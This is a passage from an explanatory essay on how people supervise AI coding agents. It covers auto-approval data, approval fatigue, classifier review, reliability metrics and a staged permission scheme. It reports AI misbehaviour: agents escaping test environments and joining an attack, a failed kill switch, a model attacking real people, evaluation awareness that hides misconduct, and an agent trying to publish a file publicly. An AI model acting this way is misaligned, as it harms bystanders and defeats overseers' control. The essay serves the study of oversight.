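| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

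A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The "longest turns" figure is the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled in about a month.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the API tool calls. This is an upper bound because, when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved, but was nearly always right when it classified a call as having nobody involved. For instance, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from the agent's user. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks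 and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible.

Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. One reason was that the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks had doubled while the staff intervened less. Another was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that one Claude model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The first reason is better, because a 50% success rate seems a good reason to keep checking the model's work, and Anthropic cautions that METR's figure is not directly comparable with the length of a turn.

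### Did trust grow?

The gradual rise in auto-approval in Claude Code shows that users rely on the agent more, which doesn't necessarily mean they trust it more. Earlier research found only a weak link between how much people trust a machine and how much they use it. Anthropic, however, wrote that the rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives the same popular interpretation in its title.

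Part of the rise may come from the default setting, since Claude Code at the time asked new users to approve each action unless they turned on auto-approval. Someone who wanted auto-approval from the start might take 20 sessions to find it, then leave it on. Their use of it would rise with experience even if their trust stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility.

The users who stay may also differ from those who leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach their 750th session but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve doubles to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The real dropout figures could be very different, but people with 750 sessions were unusual. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study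 came out.

Wu and colleagues' main survey makes this explanation more plausible. They asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. If some developers generally give agents much more autonomy than others do, a change in who uses the product can shift the average a lot.

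Better models are harder to rule out as an explanation. Users who joined in late September reached their 750th session months later, when they were probably using a newer model and certainly a newer version of Claude Code. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That is a fair point about turn length, but the auto-approval figures could still reflect time as well as experience. Comparing new and experienced users who had the same model in the same week would separate the two.

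### Harder tasks and other products

The work people gave agents was changing too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those months, the estimated value of the average session, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while sessions spent operating software, analysing data or writing documents became more common.

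The same study found that users who seemed to be experts in their task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, a difference of about 140%. Much of this gap comes from other differences between their sessions. After the researchers controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9%, so experts set off about 41% more actions than novices. This measures the effect of knowing the task, which is different from having experience with the agent. Claude also judged people's expertise partly by how precise their instructions were, and precise instructions may let an agent do more before it has to stop.

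*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone supervising three agents has a strong practical reason to stop approving every action, whatever they think of the agents' judgement.

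The mix of users also changed. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of people using Codex mainly for something other than software development had grown 137-fold on individual accounts since August 2025. These figures confirm that users of a second company's agent are handing over more and larger tasks, but they do not show how closely anyone supervises the work, and they cannot show whether a given user's habits changed.

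Public records on GitHub, a site where developers share code, partly show how much people supervise agents across companies. Agents submit their changes as pull requests, which a person can review before merging them into a project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, an index covering May and early June 2026, reports that a person had reviewed 55.7% of 230 merged requests in the more established projects. A later version, *Autonomy*, reports 45.5% of 268 for July and August.

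This fall may reflect looser oversight, though the rate for Claude Code rose from 33% to 44%. A different mix of agents may explain some of the fall, since the later index adds an agent called ZCode, whose rate was 13%. Even when a request has no recorded reviewer, the developer who gave the agent the task may have checked the code before submitting it.

### What developers say

Developers give several reasons for loosening control. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Two interviewees said they had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models, as the trust explanation predicts. In the survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor.

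Limits on the agent mattered to more of them. Eighty-two percent were more likely to give approval if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81% if its access was clearly bounded. A developer who moves an agent into a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, may let it run freely without trusting it any more than before. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers wanted reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

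Some people are tired of being asked for permission. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Such fatigue would also make auto-approval rise with experience, because the people who have used agents longest have seen the most prompts.

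Trust probably grew for some users, but the doubling in auto-approval is poor evidence of how much. Even if the whole increase came from trust, the users might have been wrong to trust the agent that much.

### Why would experienced users interrupt more?

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have given the agent more authority without giving up oversight. Anthropic also mentions the possibility that they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

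The interruption rate can't distinguish between these. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 turns.

| User | Turns with a mistake | Mistakes the user interrupts | Sound turns the user interrupts | Interruption rate | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 60 |
| Experienced, monitoring better | 100 | 80 | 10 | 9% | 20 |
| Experienced, with harder tasks | 200 | 80 | 10 | 9% | 120 |

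Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. One catches 80% of the agent's mistakes, compared with 40% for the new user. The other also catches 40%, but misses twice as many mistakes as the new user because the agent makes twice as many.

The interruption rate could also rise for reasons unrelated to vigilance or mistakes. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute, the chance is nearly 10% over a two-minute turn, so longer turns alone would raise the rate. Users who approve each action can also refuse a bad one at the prompt, but on auto-approval they have to interrupt to stop it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, so a fair comparison would count both.

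Many interruptions are evidently responses to problems. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to carry on alone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Neither set of figures is enough to tell whether experienced users are better at spotting problems.

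Some evidence suggests that people who give agents more freedom do not compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues found no link between how much autonomy developers gave agents and their use of safeguards, such as restricting what an agent could access. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. However, the developers reported their own habits, and someone who approves actions carelessly could still watch the screen closely.

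To settle the question, researchers would need to examine a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones, and mark where the agent first went wrong. They could then compare what share of mistakes new and experienced users caught, and how quickly, on similar tasks with the same model. Following the same people over time would remove the effect of some users quitting. A company could also randomly assign some new accounts to start on manual approval and others on automatic, to measure how much of the pattern comes from the default setting. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records needed for most of this work.

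### From manual approval to automatic review

Since the February study, both companies have introduced settings in which another AI system reviews actions on the user's behalf. Codex previously had two main modes. In Default, it could read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands there, but needed approval for anything else. Full Access removed those limits. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether an action may go beyond the sandbox.

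*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

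Claude Code users who tired of approving actions once had a similar choice, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could set up a sandbox, which took work to maintain, or turn off all permission prompts, which was unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

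About half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had also written standing rules that allowed certain commands. Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. Permission to run any Python program, for example, lets an agent do almost anything a Python program can do. OpenAI's researchers found similar rules among their colleagues, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with restrictions turned off.

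On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, citing tests in which auto mode blocked more dangerous commands than people did. In this mode, a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can choose another mode, and an organisation's administrators can turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

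This arrangement doesn't clearly fit any of the five roles. The agent has an approver, but the approver is a machine, and the person who set the task is mostly an observer. New users now start with this arrangement by default, so later figures on auto-approval will be even weaker evidence about whether trust grows with experience.

So far, users have given agents freedom mostly over how to do a task, and they still control what the agent sets out to do. They reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

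## Which lessons about overseeing automation hold for AI agents?

Each lesson from aviation and industry depends on a condition, and AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others. People check agents too little once the agents usually work, much as pilots and plant operators did with older machines. Giving a machine more authority after a good record transfers less well to agents, partly because an agent's maker can replace its model overnight.

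| Lesson | Condition behind it in cockpits and plants | Do AI agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People check a reliable machine too little | Faults are rare and the person has other work | Yes, in most uses |
| Skills fade when a machine does the work | The person had the skill and needs it when the machine fails | Yes, though some users never had the skill |
| A good record earns authority | The machine and its work stay much the same, and failures are independent | Often not |
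| Tests predict behaviour in use | The machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it | Doubtful for some recent models |
| Someone can withdraw authority | The stop control works in time, and someone can take over the task | Depends on the task |

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to permission requests after seeing many of them. A developer who approves an agent's commands is usually busy with other work, as participants were in the 1993 experiment on complacency, and most of the commands are harmless.

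Before it made auto mode the default, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. The refusal rate was already very low early in a session, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

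Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring human approval as well as the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

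This supports the view in Anthropic's February usage study that requiring people to approve every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. However, the testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a live database might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, since it reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

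Despite this poor result, the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense if people review a few important actions more carefully than a long stream of routine ones. Users reject plans much more readily than single commands, which suggests that they do.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand work to an agent gradually become worse at spotting its mistakes, a harm beyond careless clicking. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and present it as Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

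The evidence cited for lost skill comes mostly from other uses of AI. The most direct study covered doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the drop. Another study found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether they could catch a bad command.

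The evidence about AI agents is more descriptive. In a 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts can let errors through. They aren't evidence that anyone's ability declined, because many developers relied on tests before they had agents.

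Mitchell and colleagues also infer a potential feedback loop. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes when training the next model, the model may learn to produce more such plans, which users will scrutinise even less. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue.

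Their slogan combines fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. Fatigue can set in within a session, and breaks or fewer prompts should reduce it. Skill fades over months because people stop doing the task, and it would fade at least as fast if they let the agent work unsupervised. Cutting prompts therefore does not preserve skill, which people can keep only by regularly doing some of the work themselves. Some users, such as a developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language, never had the skill.

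One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise one step of a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. A stronger reason for doubt is that people need feedback to calibrate their trust, and someone who approves a bad command may never learn that it was bad.

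Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations of what agents are doing can be wrong, and that a tired user may not read them. So they only partly agree with another objection, that better explanations will solve the problem.

The two sides differ less in practice than their language suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to act within fixed limits without asking, with automatic checks and related changes grouped for a single review. They want employers to go further by rotating reviewers, having them do some work unaided, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. A classifier can do much of the work of approving commands, but it can't determine how the shop in the earlier example wants to charge for delivery.

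The danger of taking over too slowly may be smaller with coding agents than cockpit research suggests. A pilot may have to take over within seconds, but a developer who finds a bad edit can often stop the agent and spend an afternoon on the problem. The developer therefore depends less on quick reactions and more on understanding the code.

### What an agent's record covers

American regulators approve long ocean routes for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. The equivalent for an AI agent is a combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Changing any of these can alter the agent's behavior, and the model may be replaced within months, so an agent's track record may not apply to the version in use.

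An AI agent's tasks also change. An engine does much the same job on every flight, but a user can ask a coding agent to fix a bug and then to analyse sales figures, and success at fixing the bug is weak evidence that the agent will analyse the figures well.

Developers do cite experience with old models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. (Misalignment means that a model pursues something its makers did not intend.) One argument is the company's experience with earlier models, and the others concern training experiments, the training process and tests of the models themselves. Among the limits of its analysis, Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities or tendencies as models grow. Experience with earlier models provides some evidence about a new one, but it can't rule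 out such a change.

Copies of an agent also share their faults. Suppose a company runs 100 copies for 30 days without a failure. If failures were independent, this would count as 3,000 trials, and by the 3/n rule the company could put each copy's daily failure rate below one in 1,000. But suppose one kind of file appears on one day in 100 and makes all 100 copies fail at once. The company would still have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 30 days. Because the copies fail together, those days count as only 30 trials, which can't rule out a daily failure rate as high as one in ten.

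Large numbers of agents have already misbehaved together. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Average success and consistency

Even a record from one unchanged agent can mislead if it gives only an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore separate average success from four other properties: consistency, robustness to small changes in wording or surroundings, predictability of failure, and how much harm failures do. They measure consistency of outcome by running each task several times and averaging this quantity over all tasks:

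(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. The score for a task is 1 if every run has the same result, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Two hypothetical agents with the same average success rate on 100 tasks can have very different scores.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on 20 | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task |
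| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks expected to succeed five times out of five | 80 | 33 |

Agent A's user can learn which 20 tasks not to give it. Agent B may fail today at a task it completed yesterday, so its user can't learn which tasks to avoid and has to check every result, a kind of work people do badly. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent useful, however, because an agent that always fails also gets a consistency score of 1.

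Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. Reliability improved only slightly, while average success rose much more. The tested models predate those released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

They leave harm out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Aviation also treats catastrophic failures separately, with a target of no more than one per billion flight hours.

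### Behaviour in tests and in use

Language models can recognise signs of a test without anyone programming them to. Conventional machines, such as a jet engine on a test stand, generally can't. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception because engineers had programmed them to cut their emissions during official tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in December 2026 that one model often considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts the figure at 96% of runs in one test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says more broadly that many properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

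A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it considers this possibility. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internals and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for another recent model. But cheema complains that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which an overseer needs to know.

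Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 1% of the tasks it doesn't. If it treats 96% of test tasks and 10% of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.14% of test tasks and 0.91% of real ones, nearly seven times as often. These figures are invented, and the true gap could be zero. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the gap, because they would all have the same bias.

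AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An AI agent that mistakes a real setting for a simulated one can do direct harm. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model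 reasons that the setting is simulated. That seems right, because a model that can make this mistake in an evaluation could also make it in real use.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI applied graduated autonomy to training in 2026, when it twice withdrew authority from its most capable models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training for two weeks. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

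OpenAI's improvements were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. Kahn quotes OpenAI as saying that before resuming training, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

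On 23 October, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had resumed training in offline environments and had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model on the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

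Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the models are doing. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more actions after the order, and 1,000 such agents could take 35,000. The limit also doesn't include the time someone needs to notice the problem.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

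The pause shows that a company can withdraw authority even when doing so hurts it considerably. But OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them, while an airline has to satisfy a regulator. In November, OpenAI began what its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as independent evaluation of its models and monitoring by four outside organisations. This should make the next such decision easier to check.

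AISI made a similar decision about its own work after the July incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made these changes by October and could resume most of its testing. When an organisation publishes its conditions in advance, as AISI did, outsiders can at least see whether it relaxes them later.

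An ordinary business can cancel an agent's access in a moment, but someone then has to do the agent's work. If its staff have forgotten how to do it, or have left, the business is in the same position as the paper mill at Mansfield, which could not run without its computers.

### Logs, repeated trials and reversible actions

Agents also have advantages that aircraft lack. Software can log every command an agent runs and every reply it receives, so investigators can usually reconstruct what it did. They have more difficulty establishing why, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

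Repeated trials are also much cheaper with AI agents. A developer can give an agent the same task 100 times in copies of the same environment, or rerun last month's tasks on a new model before it acts on real systems, whereas an airline can't repeat a landing with the same gust of wind. Mitchell and colleagues caution that thorough testing of long tasks is still too expensive for most companies that use agents, and repetition doesn't remove the bias from a model recognising a test.

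Many of an agent's actions are reversible, and a system can make others reversible by delaying them. For example, a shop can hold a refund for a day before sending the money. Publication is harder to undo. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. Deleting the file later would not have helped if someone had already copied it.

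### A permission scheme for one agent

Suppose an online shop sometimes overcharges customers for delivery and wants an agent to refund them. About 100 customers a day have a valid claim. The agent can recommend or pay a refund but can't refuse one, and it passes doubtful claims to staff. An error therefore means a refund that the shop didn't owe. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to start | Limits |
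|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts | Recommend refunds, which staff pay | 100 old claims run five times each, with the right answer every time on at least 95 | No access to payments |
| 2. Small refunds | Pay up to $20 after a 24-hour hold | 475 new drafts for refunds up to $20, with at most one error | $1,000 a day for all copies together |
| 3. Larger refunds | Pay up to $100 after the same hold | 475 new drafts for refunds of $20 to $100, with at most one error, and three months at stage 2 without a withdrawal | $3,000 a day for all copies together |

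The first test uses repeated runs because an average would hide inconsistency. At each later stage, the agent must show that it can do the new work before it gets the authority to do it. A good record with $10 refunds would not show that it can judge a $90 claim. A third party could also vouch for the agent by describing its behavior in something like the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose, but the shop would still need evidence from its own claims.

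If an agent makes one error in 475 drafts, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. A test that allows at most one error in 475 drafts would fail an agent with a true error rate of 0.2% about a quarter of the time, which is inconvenient, but it would pass an agent with a true rate of 1% only 5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that staff notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2%, and if they do as badly as Anthropic's testers, it exceeds 7%. Staff therefore record their own decision on each claim before they see the agent's draft, and a second person settles any disagreement. Once the agent is paying refunds, staff check 20 randomly chosen refunds from those on hold each working day. A manager plants five false claims a week among them, and if staff miss any, the software cancels them before they are paid.

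| What triggers a withdrawal | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a limit or tries to use a system it has no permission for | Cuts off every copy's access to payments at once and investigates |
| Staff find two or more errors in a week's 100 checks | Moves the agent back one stage |
| The supplier changes the model, or the shop changes the instructions or tools | Returns the agent to drafts until it passes again on 475 new claims |
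| Staff miss more than four of the last 20 planted errors | Returns the agent to drafts and changes the reviewers |

An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would trigger the second rule by chance about once a year. If its error rate rose to 3%, it would have an 80% chance of triggering the rule in the first week. The third rule requires about a week of extra staff time for each update, so the shop has a reason to choose a supplier that lets it keep the same model for several months. One day a month, staff handle every claim without the agent. This maintains their skill and tests whether the shop can still manage if it has to withdraw the agent's authority.

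Several things would remain unproven. A few hundred clean drafts are almost no evidence against a fault that appears once in 100,000 claims, so the daily cap has to limit the damage. Past claims came mostly from honest customers, and people who set out to cheat the agent might succeed much more often. The model might also behave differently when it pays refunds than when it only drafts them. Staff might spot planted errors more easily than real ones, in which case the shop would overestimate how well they check. Anthropic's experiment measured people's attention during a single session, so it doesn't show whether staff who check refunds every day for a year would stay good at it.
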